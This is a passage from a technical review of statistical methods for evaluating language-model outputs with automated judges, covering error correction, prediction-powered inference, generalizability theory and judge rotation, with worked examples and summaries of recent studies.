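Uncorrected metrics matched the human verdict on only about half of the pairs. In most of the errors, the difference was significant under the metric but not in the human ratings. With the protocol, no pair got the opposite winner. This is good evidence against testing a metric's raw preferences for significance.

It is much weaker evidence for the error model. The protocol used about 40% of the human ratings on average with a metric, and 43% without one. So of the 60 points saved, 57 came from no longer rating pairs that were already decided, and a team could save those with no metric and no error table. Even a simulated ideal metric lowered the figure only to 38%. (The paper also says that the metrics brought the estimated preferences closer to the full human evaluation, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.08 compared with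 0.6. Its own table gives 0.05 to 0.07 for the version without a metric, so the 0.6 looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

According to the abstract, the protocol reaches the human verdict in 95% of cases, but none of the results with a metric in the table above reaches 95%, and translation is at 65%. In every disagreement on translation, the protocol found a winner and the full human evaluation did not. The protocol checks for a winner after every batch, which raises the risk of a false positive, as it did for the SummPT team. This is a more likely cause than the one the paper suggests, which is that the extra metric ratings revealed real differences that the human ratings were too few to show. The protocol also disagreed on 35% of the pairs when it used no metric ratings, so the extra ratings can't be the main reason.

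The decision rule also ignores draws. If people prefer A for 2% of inputs and B for 1%, and see no difference in the other 97%, A will be the statistically significant winner given enough ratings. The paper raises the question of whether A is really better in such a case.

### Errors that differ by system

Both ZHAW papers found that a judge's errors differ from system to system, so it is risky to measure them once and reuse them for other systems. But a separate error table for every pair of systems takes a lot of human rating.

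Suppose systems A and B each produce 80% good outputs. The judge accepts 90% of the good outputs from both, but it rejects 70% of A's bad outputs and only 50% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more fluent. It therefore accepts 78% of A's outputs and 82% of B's. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A gives 80% for A and 86.7% for B, which widens B's false lead from 4 points to 6.7.

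When a correction uses the same r and s for both systems, the difference between the corrected scores is the difference between the raw scores divided by J. Such a correction can bring both scores closer to the truth, but it can't fix a wrong ranking, because dividing by J doesn't change which system is ahead. The division also increases the error bar by at least the same factor as the difference.

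*Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a metric favours one of two systems, A and B. An error counts as 1 if it turns a draw into a win for A, and 2 if it turns a win for B into a win for A. Errors in B's favour count the same with a minus sign. The Favi-Score is the average over all errors, so it ranges from −2 to 2. If a metric's only errors are ten wins for B that it gives to A, the score is 2. If it also gives ten of A's wins to B, the score is 0.

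Multiplying the Favi-Score by the number of errors gives the change in A's lead over B. A metric with a score of 0 therefore reproduces the lead that people gave A, however many errors it makes on individual texts. The score alone doesn't show how far the errors shift the lead, because that also depends on how many there are. A metric with a score of 2 that errs on 1% of inputs shifts the lead by 2 percentage points, while one with a score of 0.25 that errs on 40% shifts it by 10. This may be why the Favi-Score was only weakly related to whether a metric picked the right winner (a correlation of −0.25).

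All the metrics in the study showed some favouritism, including ChatGPT used as a judge of translations. The clearest example is COMET-22, a trained translation metric. People ranked a human translation joint first among nine "systems", but COMET-22 ranked it much lower and was biased against it in every comparison. Favouritism can also exaggerate a correct result. People preferred one system to another in 24.1% of cases and the reverse in 18.6%, a lead of 5.5 points. Under COMET-22, the same system led by 15.3 points.

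Graded scores have a similar problem. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examines XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with people in a 2023 translation competition. Experts had scored the translations by subtracting points for errors, so a perfect translation scores 0. Among Chinese–English translations with an XCOMET score of 0.7, those by the system that people rated best averaged −5.2 from the experts, and those by the system they rated worst averaged −10.2.

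The researchers then fitted one curve that converts XCOMET scores to human scores for all 15 systems together. By that curve, XCOMET underrated the best system by 0.8 points and overrated the worst by 2.0. It ranked the worst system 12th instead of 15th. The gap between the most overrated and most underrated systems was 2.8 points for XCOMET and 1.6 for GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors. Random halves of a single system's ratings differed by up to 0.9 points, so chance doesn't explain the 1.6-point gap. For English–German, the gap was 2.6 points and random halves differed by up to 2.9, so that gap could be due to chance.

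Part of the gap would appear even with a perfectly fair judge, one whose error rates are the same for every system. If the judge with r = 0.9 and s = 0.7 is fair in this sense, an accepted output is good 92% of the time when 80% of a system's outputs are good, but 67% of the time when only 40% are. A single curve fitted to both systems ignores this difference. It would estimate 68% and 52% good outputs, shrinking both estimates toward their average and so underrating the better system and overrating the worse one. XCOMET's results show the same pattern. XCOMET does misrank systems, but the 2024 measure mixes unfair treatment with this shrinkage. Converting acceptance rates with r and s avoids the shrinkage, provided r and s are the same for all systems.

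### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method dispenses with the error table. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human ratings of a random sample and uses the judge to check whether that sample was unusually good or bad:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the other outputs − judge's score on the sample)

Suppose people accept 80% of 200 outputs, and the judge accepts 78% of the same 200 and 75% of another 1,000. The judge's acceptance rate is 3 points higher on the sample that people rated than on the larger set. With λ = 1, as in the original version of the method, the estimate of the human acceptance rate is therefore 80 + (75 − 78), or 77%. If the judge's acceptance rate for this system is always 5 points too high, that error cancels out in the subtraction. The method also works with graded scores, for which an error table would need many more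 entries.

With a mediocre judge, λ = 1 gives the judge too much influence. In the example, the margin would be 5.8 points, slightly wider than the 5.5 from the human ratings alone. An improved version, PPI++, uses the λ that minimizes the margin. Here that is 0.47, which gives an estimate of 78.6% and a margin of 4.7 points, the same margin as the Bayesian combination. As a judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human ratings alone.

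The older correction is the same formula with a different λ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one set of human ratings for another system requires λ = 1/J, which is 1.67 in the example. The estimate is then 75%, with a margin of about 9 points. If J were 0.1, λ would be 10, and every chance difference between the two sets of outputs would be multiplied by 10.

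The number of human ratings that prediction-powered inference can save is also limited by ρ, the correlation between human and automated ratings of individual outputs. With unlimited automated ratings and the best λ, n human ratings give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) human ratings would give alone. HALUC, the judge in the SummPT story, has a correlation of 0.45. Even if it rated millions of summaries, combining its ratings with 300 human ratings would give an estimate only as precise as about 376 human ratings alone.

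Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a more general limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half. The formula above helps explain why for yes-or-no ratings. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are correct, and the judge is right about 90% of them. A judge with this accuracy is most useful when all its errors are rejections of correct answers. Its ρ² is then 0.44, so each human rating is worth 1.8 ratings without the judge. This value approaches 2 as both accuracies approach 100%, but never exceeds 2.

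A strong judge can save many human ratings when the systems being evaluated are weak. The judge that was right 99% of the time on systems with 60% good outputs could reduce the smallest detectable difference from 2.7 points to 0.7, which would otherwise take about 15 times as many human ratings. The limit applies when a laboratory evaluates a new model that may be better than any available judge. In that case, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in real tests were even smaller than the proven maximum.

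The condition is hard to meet when faults are rare. If 94% of a system's summaries are free of hallucinations, a judge must classify more than 94% of them correctly to avoid the limit. A useless judge that passes every summary is right 94% of the time, so high accuracy does not prove that a judge will save any human work.

### Results with language-model judges

Most of the ZHAW tests used metrics that are now old. Language-model judges are often more accurate, so they could further reduce the number of human ratings needed, but the same kinds of error can still bias a comparison. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to these judges and calculates confidence intervals that account for uncertainty from both the judged outputs and the human-rated ones. It also shows that a team can reuse r and s on other data if the judge's verdict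 depends only on whether an answer is correct.

Fiedler tested what happens when that condition fails. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Two larger models judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points:

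| | Maths, judge Mistral Large | Maths, judge Gemma 4 31B | Biology, judge Mistral Large | Biology, judge Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction shared by both models | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate correction for each model | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

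Gemma was the better model on biology, but both judges put Qwen well ahead. The shared correction widened this false lead, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have trusted the wrong result. The raw differences already had the wrong sign, and the correction only enlarged them by dividing by J, so it did not reverse the sign as Fiedler describes. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction changed a difference of −12.7 to about −33.

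Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. On biology with Mistral Large as the judge, it ran from −64 to +53 points, because J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. Separate correction also used twice as many known answers as shared correction.

PPI++ was the only method that got the direction of the difference right on biology, but it overestimated the size by about 9 points. With twice as many known answers, it still estimated differences of 14.2 and 13.3 points, and three of its four biology intervals lay entirely above the true difference. In theory, the method should have little bias when the human-rated answers are a random sample. A chance imbalance in the sampled questions could explain the overestimate, and would affect both judges in the same way. Repeating the experiment with many random samples would show whether chance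 was the cause.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, ΔJ. On biology, ΔJ was about −0.3 for both judges, which would have been a clear warning. On maths, the intervals for ΔJ included zero and so gave no warning, even though the shared correction produced a significant difference that did not exist. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which is weak evidence that the two values were equal.

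Even when ΔJ is zero, sharing a correction between two models can be unsafe, because r and s can differ while J stays the same. Suppose the judge has r = 0.9 and s = 0.7 on one model, and r = 0.7 and s = 0.9 on the other, so J is 0.6 for both. If each model gets 80% of its answers right, the judge accepts 78% of the first model's answers and 58% of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's r and s gives estimates of 80% and 47%. Teams should therefore compare r and s separately. Fiedler recommends reporting both, but treats ΔJ as the main test of whether sharing is safe.

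In Fiedler's simulations, which had a true difference of 5 points, PPI++ stayed close to its nominal 95% coverage however good or bad the judge was. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw judge. Fiedler acknowledges that the simulations suited methods that calibrate on each model separately. The MMLU-Pro questions also have one correct answer each, so human labels for open-ended texts such as summaries would be noisier.

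*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the judge's error rates together with the system's score, under constraints on those rates. In the first example, a team sure that s lies between 0.6 and 0.8 could already narrow the share of good outputs to between 76% and 83%. The method can also use different error rates for different kinds of output, which would help if a judge is reliable on short summaries but not on long ones. But the constraints have to be right, and a team needs human ratings or earlier experience to choose them.

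Statistical models can also correct judges that compare two outputs. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tries to find the best few of many items with a limited number of comparisons by a language model. When the ranking model ignored the judge's bias, choosing the most informative comparisons raised the share of the true top items found only from 0.50 to 0.51. Choosing comparisons this way and modeling the bias helped more together than separately. In a test with 100 items and a Llama model as the judge, the full method raised the share of the true top ten found from 0.60 to 0.80.

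That result is consistent with the ZHAW protocol, where choosing what to rate next produced almost all of the savings, because that protocol chooses pairs for people to rate. More human ratings of a close pair bring the estimate nearer to what people think, while more ratings from a biased judge bring it nearer to what the judge would say.

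## Studies that measure the variance of a whole pipeline

Even a corrected score depends on choices that another team could reasonably have made differently, such as which judge to use, how to word its prompt, what *temperature* to set (how much randomness goes into its output) and whether to run it more than once. Pipeline studies vary these choices and measure how much the score changes.

### Generalizability theory

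Most of these studies use *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests. First, in a *G-study*, every judge scores every item under every prompt several times, and researchers estimate a variance component for each source. Then, in a *decision study*, or *D-study*, they use those components to predict the error of untried designs.

Crossing every factor with every other lets researchers separate the sources of variation. When one judge scores one item repeatedly with the same prompt, the scores can differ only because of run-to-run variation, which is the *residual*. A difference between two judges' averages over all items suggests a judge component. The *item-by-judge interaction* is disagreement about particular items, for example when one judge is stricter than another on summary 12 but more lenient on summary 40. The interaction and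 residual also contribute slightly to differences between judges' averages, so the estimate of the judge component subtracts their contribution.

For N items, J judges and R repetitions, the error variance of the overall average follows the earlier formula for a shared group of raters, with the remaining variance split in two:

variance = items / N + judges / J + (item by judge) / (N × J) + residual / (N × J × R)

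In this invented example, one judge scores each summary once, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source | Component | Contribution with 100 items | With 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.000009 |
| Judges | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Item by judge | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.000004 |
| Residual | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| True standard error | | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| Naive standard error | | 0.039 | 0.004 |

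The naive standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N. It leaves out the judge component because a lenient judge raises every score equally, which doesn't change their spread. With 100 items, a nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value about 77% of the time. With 10,000 items, this falls to about 12%, because more items narrow the interval without changing the judge's leniency.

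The judge component accounts for under 2% of the variance of a single score, but 62% of the error variance with 100 items and over 99% with 10,000. So a chart of variance components can give a poor idea of what limits a study.

The formula also shows how to allocate judge calls. Adding 400 summaries with the same judge, for a total of 500 calls, lowers the standard error only from 0.063 to 0.053. Having five judges each score the original 100 summaries also takes 500 calls but lowers it to 0.039. Dividing those 100 summaries among five judges, 20 each, lowers it to 0.045 with no extra calls.

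All of this assumes the team wants to know what judges in general would say. If it only wants this one judge's average opinion, the judge component isn't error and the naive figure is right.

Repeating a run improves reliability less than varying the judge or the prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated data, in which three language models score 120 requests by English learners under four prompts, five times each. Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs is about 0.93, but the *generalizability coefficient*, generalizability theory's measure of reliability, is 0.74 for a single run when prompts and models count as sources of error. Five runs raise the coefficient to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88.

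### Total Evaluation Error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to language-model pipelines under the name *Total Evaluation Error*. The main experiment used four chatbots' responses to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Dropping three refusals left 141 items. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged whether each response was safe, eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

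The item-by-judge interaction made up 43.9% of the variance. Run-to-run variation made up 28%, differences between items in the same hazard category made up 18%, and prompt wording and temperature each made up less than 5%. About 94% of verdicts were "safe", and the judges were unanimous on most items. They disagreed mainly about which of the few borderline responses were unsafe, not about the overall rate of unsafe responses.

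The D-study predicts that doubling the number of items would cut the error variance by 38.7%, and that using one judge instead of three would raise it by 106%. Adding five repetitions would change it by less than 0.1%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. The full design costs 120 times as much and reduces the standard error by only another 3%.

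Messing tested ordinary error bars on the 45 pipelines that use one judge, one prompt and one temperature, by checking how often each pipeline's 95% interval contained the average over all 45. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam without a judge, so Messing varied which of three models took the exam instead, and checked the intervals against each model's own average.

| Task | How far the naive standard error was too small | Naive intervals containing the target | Intervals with the omitted sources added |
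|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, yes or no | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Political ideology, 1 to 5 | 41% | 49% | 93% |
| MMLU | 57% | 93% | 93% |

These percentages correspond to 36, 22 and 42 of the 45 pipelines. Because 15 pipelines share each judge, they provide far fewer than 45 independent tests. On safety and ideology, every pipeline also scored the same items as the average it was compared with, so the test can't show whether the intervals correctly account for the choice of items. The drop to 49% is still large enough to take seriously. In a simulation, naive coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000, but Messing had rescaled the prompt, judge and temperature effects to make each omission visible.

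Messing attributes the lower coverage on safety to the item-by-judge interaction, but that is probably not the main cause. When a judge is unusually strict or lenient on particular items, the spread of its scores widens, so the naive standard error already includes this effect, as in the invented example. More likely causes are effects that shift a whole run, such as a judge that is lenient overall or a wording that makes one judge stricter.

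The MMLU results support this. Prompt wording and its interaction with the model together account for only 2% of the variance, and Messing calls prompt sensitivity negligible. But when the published components are put into the D-study formula, these two sources account for about four-fifths of the error variance for one model answering 200 questions under one prompt. Once all 200 available questions were in use, the recommended design reached half the error of a single-prompt evaluation by averaging over several prompts.

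### How firm the 44% is

The item-by-judge share of the variance depends on the scale. The main analysis treats a safety verdict, which is either 0 or 1, as an ordinary number, and the share is 44%. A logistic model uses log-odds instead, and the share rises to 87%. Log-odds stretch differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 94% to 98% safe is a change of 1.1 units, while going from 50% to 54% is a change of 0.16. Only the largest source of variance keeps its rank in the logistic model, although Messing says that the ranking survives the change. Run-to-run variation falls from second place to fourth.

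A team that reports a percentage of safe responses needs the error of that percentage, so the ordinary scale is more practical. Neither share should be applied to a benchmark with a different rate of unsafe responses.

The item-by-judge share also depends on the judges. In a further comparison, it was 60.6% for three leading commercial models and 28.3% for three open-weight models, so stronger judges evidently don't necessarily agree more. The share for the original three judges was 23.8% in this comparison rather than the earlier 43.9%, and the paper's main text doesn't explain the difference.

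The model leaves out interactions between three sources, such as a judge reacting to one wording only on certain items, so their variance goes into the residual. Two that Messing tested were statistically significant, but each accounted for less than 2% of the variance, so leaving these interactions out seems to lose little.

A more serious omission is the interaction between the judge and the system being evaluated. Each safety item pairs a prompt with one chatbot's response. If a judge likes the way one chatbot phrases its refusals, adding items won't average out that preference, because it also affects the judge's ratings of that chatbot's new responses. The model counts the preference as disagreement about individual items, so the D-study wrongly predicts that more items will average it out.

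Messing also compared pipelines with nine people who had judged whether 50 responses about state institutions favoured one country over another. Single pipelines agreed with the majority of the nine on an average of 76.3% of the responses, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80% and outperformed 73% of the single pipelines. The average is therefore a safe choice for a team that can't tell in advance which pipeline is best.

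The pipelines matched the human majority every time on the third of responses where their verdicts varied least, and 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most. A team with money for a few human ratings would do best to spend it on the responses where the verdicts vary most.

Unmeasured variance also lets developers pick a flattering result. In a simulation based on the ideology ratings, trying ten configurations and reporting the best added 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Averaging over eight prompts instead of one reduced that gain by 12%, and averaging over three judges by 30%.

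Few teams will want to pay for tens of thousands of calls per task. In a pilot with 30 items, three prompts and five repetitions, the largest source of variance was the same as in the full ideology study. The pilot's prediction of the error variance was within 5.8% for side-by-side comparisons but 25.5% too low for the five-point ratings. Because the pilot was a subset of the full data, predictions from a new sample would probably be somewhat less accurate.

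### A ceiling on what more items can do

*Ask Which, Not How Good* focuses on the missing interaction between system and judge. Messing treats the item as the thing being measured, which suits questions like "what share of these responses is safe?", while Anand treats the system that way, which suits "which system is better?" When systems are compared, a judge's overall leniency cancels out, but a bias toward one system does not.

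Let S be the variance between systems and SJ the system-by-judge variance. As the number of items grows, the generalizability coefficient for one judge approaches

ceiling = S / (S + SJ)

The number of items appears nowhere in this formula. These are the ceilings when judges rate each answer separately on a 0–5 scale:

| Items | All nine judges | Six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
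| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Items chosen because they separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 |

By convention, a value of 0.8 is good enough. No item set reaches this threshold with all nine judges. Three of the nine are a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of a model already on the panel. When these are excluded, only MT-Bench falls short. Anand treats the result from the remaining six judges as the main one, which is fair because nobody would choose the other three as judges.

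A single judge needs many more items as the coefficient approaches its ceiling. With MT-Bench's own prompt, reaching a coefficient of 0.75 takes two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77. Reaching 0.78 takes three judges with 30 items or one judge with 209. One judge can't reach 0.80 with any number of items.

A better prompt raises the ceiling at no extra cost per call. On matched data, replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. With 30 items, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Comparing answers side by side raised the ceiling to 0.986, although that estimate is based on only 11 systems.

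Messing's results seem to show the opposite, since side-by-side comparison made judges disagree more about ideology. When asked which of two texts was more conservative, Claude Haiku picked the first in 5–15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22–34% and Gemini in 55–71%. These biases matter a great deal to someone who wants the percentage itself, but they mostly cancel in Anand's design, where every system is compared with the same baseline and appears in both positions.

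A low ceiling can also mean that the systems are nearly equal. If S is four times SJ, the ceiling is 0.8. If a more closely matched set of systems halves S, the ceiling drops to 0.67, although the judge is no worse. For this reason Anand prefers to report the smallest detectable difference, which doesn't involve S.

Anand found 17 papers that reported improvements on MT-Bench, with a median improvement of 0.17 points after conversion to a 0–5 scale. All 17 improvements are below 0.54 points, the smallest difference detectable with one judge and the benchmark's 80 questions. The improvements may still be real, but one judge's scores are weak evidence for them. The 0.54 figure comes from the generic rubric and the nine-judge panel, so the papers' own set-ups may have been able to detect smaller differences.

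Adding judges helps only if they are really different. Serving the same model through another provider produced at most 5% of the disagreement found between distinct models. Among five open-weight judges, disagreement was 2.17 times as large between model families as within them.

### Rotating the judges

An evaluation can use more judges without making more calls, as dividing the 100 summaries among five judges showed. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) have the judges take turns in a fixed order, and each scores the same number of responses. They tested this with five language models, which were both the judges and the systems being judged, on MT-Bench and on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy conversations.

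Their data show the pattern from the invented example. On MT-Bench, differences in judges' leniency make up roughly 18–29% of the variance of individual scores, depending on the system, but more than 94% of the variance of one judge's average score over 80 questions.

With five judge calls per question, a team can have all five judges score one response, or have the system write five responses and give each to a different judge. In the table, G is the variance between a system's responses to the same question, J is the variance between judges, and E is the residual. The last two columns show how often the top system differed from the one the full panel preferred.

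| Use of five calls per question | Error variance × number of calls | Wrong top system, MT-Bench | MindEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | Grows with the number of calls | 51% | 20% |
| Five responses, a random judge for each | G + J + E | 33% | 0% |
| One response, all five judges | 5G + E | 27% | 0% |
| Five responses, judges in rotation | G + E | 20% | 0% |

The formulas leave out the choice of questions, which affects all four in the same way. Rotation does best because every judge has equal weight and no two judges score the same response. With ten times the budget, the error rate on MT-Bench falls to 0.2% with rotation but stays near 50% with a single judge.

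The MT-Bench figures overstate the problem. The panel's average scores for the top two systems were 8.75 and 8.72 out of 10, so picking the "wrong" winner often meant choosing between near equals. One of the five judges, Qwen 2.5 7B, was a small model whose ranking had little in common with the panel's. It rated itself joint first, while the panel put it last. Judge effects would probably be smaller without this judge.

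On MindEval, any method with several judges correctly identified the top system every time. The main gain therefore comes from using several judges, and the exact rotation matters less. Rotation is still worth using because it costs the same as a single judge. The questions should be in random order, or one judge may get all the maths questions.

Rotation cancels each judge's average difference from the panel. If a judge is lenient on reasoning and strict on creative writing, that variation stays in the residual. A team also can't measure a judge's leniency on one benchmark and reuse it on another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

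### Why the largest source differs between tasks

These are the shares of variance in Messing's four datasets:

| Task | Items in the same category | Item by judge | Judge | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, yes or no | 18% | 44% | under 1% | 28% |
| Ideology, 1 to 5 | 72% | 13% | 2% | 9% |
| Ideology, which of two | 13% | 30% | 21% | 31% |
| MMLU | 43% | no judge | no judge | 20% |

Messing suggests that when answers are verifiable, scores vary mainly because some questions are harder than others, since nobody has to interpret anything. Judges can disagree about what counts when the construct is open to interpretation. Messing says that broader evidence is needed to establish this as a general pattern, but it is plausible and fits the earlier results on vague definitions.

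The largest source of variance depends on the response format as well as the subject. The two ideology rows cover the same subject and use the same judges, but their largest sources differ. On a five-point scale, texts can differ clearly in how conservative they are, so items are the largest source. A choice between two texts removes much of that spread, so the judges' habits account for a larger share of the remaining variance.

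The choice of items has a similar effect. On MindEval, the variance between scenarios was 0.005 to 0.034, compared with 0.39 to 1.53 on MT-Bench. MindEval's shorter scale explains part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues also point out that all its scenarios test the same skills with different patients, while MT-Bench mixes eight kinds of question. Each MindEval score also covers a ten-turn conversation, so lucky and unlucky replies average out.

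A component's share of the total variance can grow just because another component shrank. In the safety data, almost all responses were safe, so items varied little and the disagreements looked large by comparison. For planning, a team should use the variance components themselves, not their shares, with the formula for its own design.

### Few judges and small samples

Measuring how much judges vary requires many judges, but most studies have three to five. In Kishore's simulation, the variance component for differences in severity between three models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. At the top of that interval, the models' average scores would typically differ by two points on a scale from 0 to 5, which is hard to believe given that the observed averages range from 2.41 to 2.97.

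A Bayesian model can rule out such values with a prior. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES is a software package for *hierarchical* Bayesian models, intended to work even for evaluations with 20 data points or fewer. These models estimate related quantities together, so the estimate for a group with little data also uses data from the other groups. Suppose a system's summaries pass a check 60% of the time on average, and pass rates for different types of meeting have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If nine of ten board-meeting summaries pass, a simple hierarchical estimate of their pass rate is about 69% instead of 90%. If 90 of 100 pass, the estimate rises to 84%, because a larger sample gets more weight relative to the overall average.

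The same borrowing works for judges and prompts, and the results include full posterior distributions. With only three judges, however, the width of the final interval depends heavily on the prior for the judge component. Reporting the result under two or three reasonable priors would show how much the width changes.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3), the full report behind the summary quoted earlier, takes a related approach. It recommends *generalized linear mixed models*, regressions that can handle right-or-wrong answers and give every question its own difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency, tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

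These models separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A system can score 83% by always answering the same 83 of 100 questions correctly, or by having an 83% chance on every question. Asking each question again improves the estimate only in the second case. Models scored about 83% on both word problems about tables and judging logical arguments. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems, but their scores varied more from one table problem to another.

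The right error bar also depends on this distinction. For accuracy on a fixed set of questions, only the variation within questions matters, and NIST found that the usual standard error makes the intervals too wide. For accuracy on similar questions in general, the usual standard error is valid. Repeated trials or a mixed model can give narrower intervals, but a mixed model needs more assumptions.

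All three of NIST's benchmarks have known answers, so the NIST examples have no judge component. A team scoring summaries would have to add one, or its model would produce intervals that are too narrow, as the naive formula does.

### What reliability coefficients can't show

Some teams try to assess a judge without a second judge, a second prompt or any human labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026; a different Zhu) argues that three statistics borrowed from classical test theory for this purpose reflect the texts being judged at least as much as the judge itself.

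Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points, marking each point as present or absent. Zhu had built the answers from those points, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. These are the three statistics for the judge and for a perfect scorer, with a pass mark of five points where one is needed:

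| Statistic | What it measures | Judge | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | Whether answers with one point tend to have the others | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | How far answers are from the pass mark, relative to the error from using only ten points | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | Whether pass or fail reflects a wider set of possible points | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Accuracy against the correct verdicts | Whether pass or fail is right | 0.928 | 1 |

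A perfect scorer gets a mediocre value on the first three, and on two of them the flawed judge does better. KR-20 mainly reflects how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing that spread moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. If all the answers are about equally good, there is no reason to expect the ten points to correlate, however accurate the judge is.

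A judge's mistakes can raise KR-20. It would have been about 0.47 if the judge had made its errors independently, but the errors clustered within answers and questions, which made the points look more consistent and raised KR-20 to 0.52.

Zhu tested only one judge on artificial answers to 13 questions, and the task was close to spotting sentences. But the argument depends on the design rather than on these numbers. With one judge and one prompt, no calculation can estimate the variance due to the judge, because nothing about the judge varied.

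Generalizability studies can answer this objection because they vary the judge and the prompt. Zhu accepts that as a remedy, along with correct labels, but adds that any reliability ratio still depends on the spread of the texts. Anand's ceiling likewise depends on the spread of the systems. Zhu therefore recommends also computing each coefficient for the correct labels and reporting the spread next to it.

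Using several judges does not remove a bias they all share. Kishore simulated data in which all three models reward long answers more than human raters do. Each standard deviation of extra length raises the models' scores by 0.23 points relative to the human scores, so a researcher using them would overrate any group of learners that writes more. The average over four prompts and three models is still excellent by the usual standards, with a generalizability coefficient of 0.93, a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, and almost the same mean as those scores. In generalizability theory, whatever the judges agree on counts as signal, so the shared bias increased the coefficient.

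Real judges show a similar gap between agreeing with one another and being right. When Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of items from ten to fifty on a set of news summaries, the generalizability coefficient rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

Kishore finds the length bias by subtracting the human score from the panel's score for each text and checking whether the difference grows with length. The same check could be used for any other feature that shouldn't affect the score. In Zhu's study, the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a sensible place to start.
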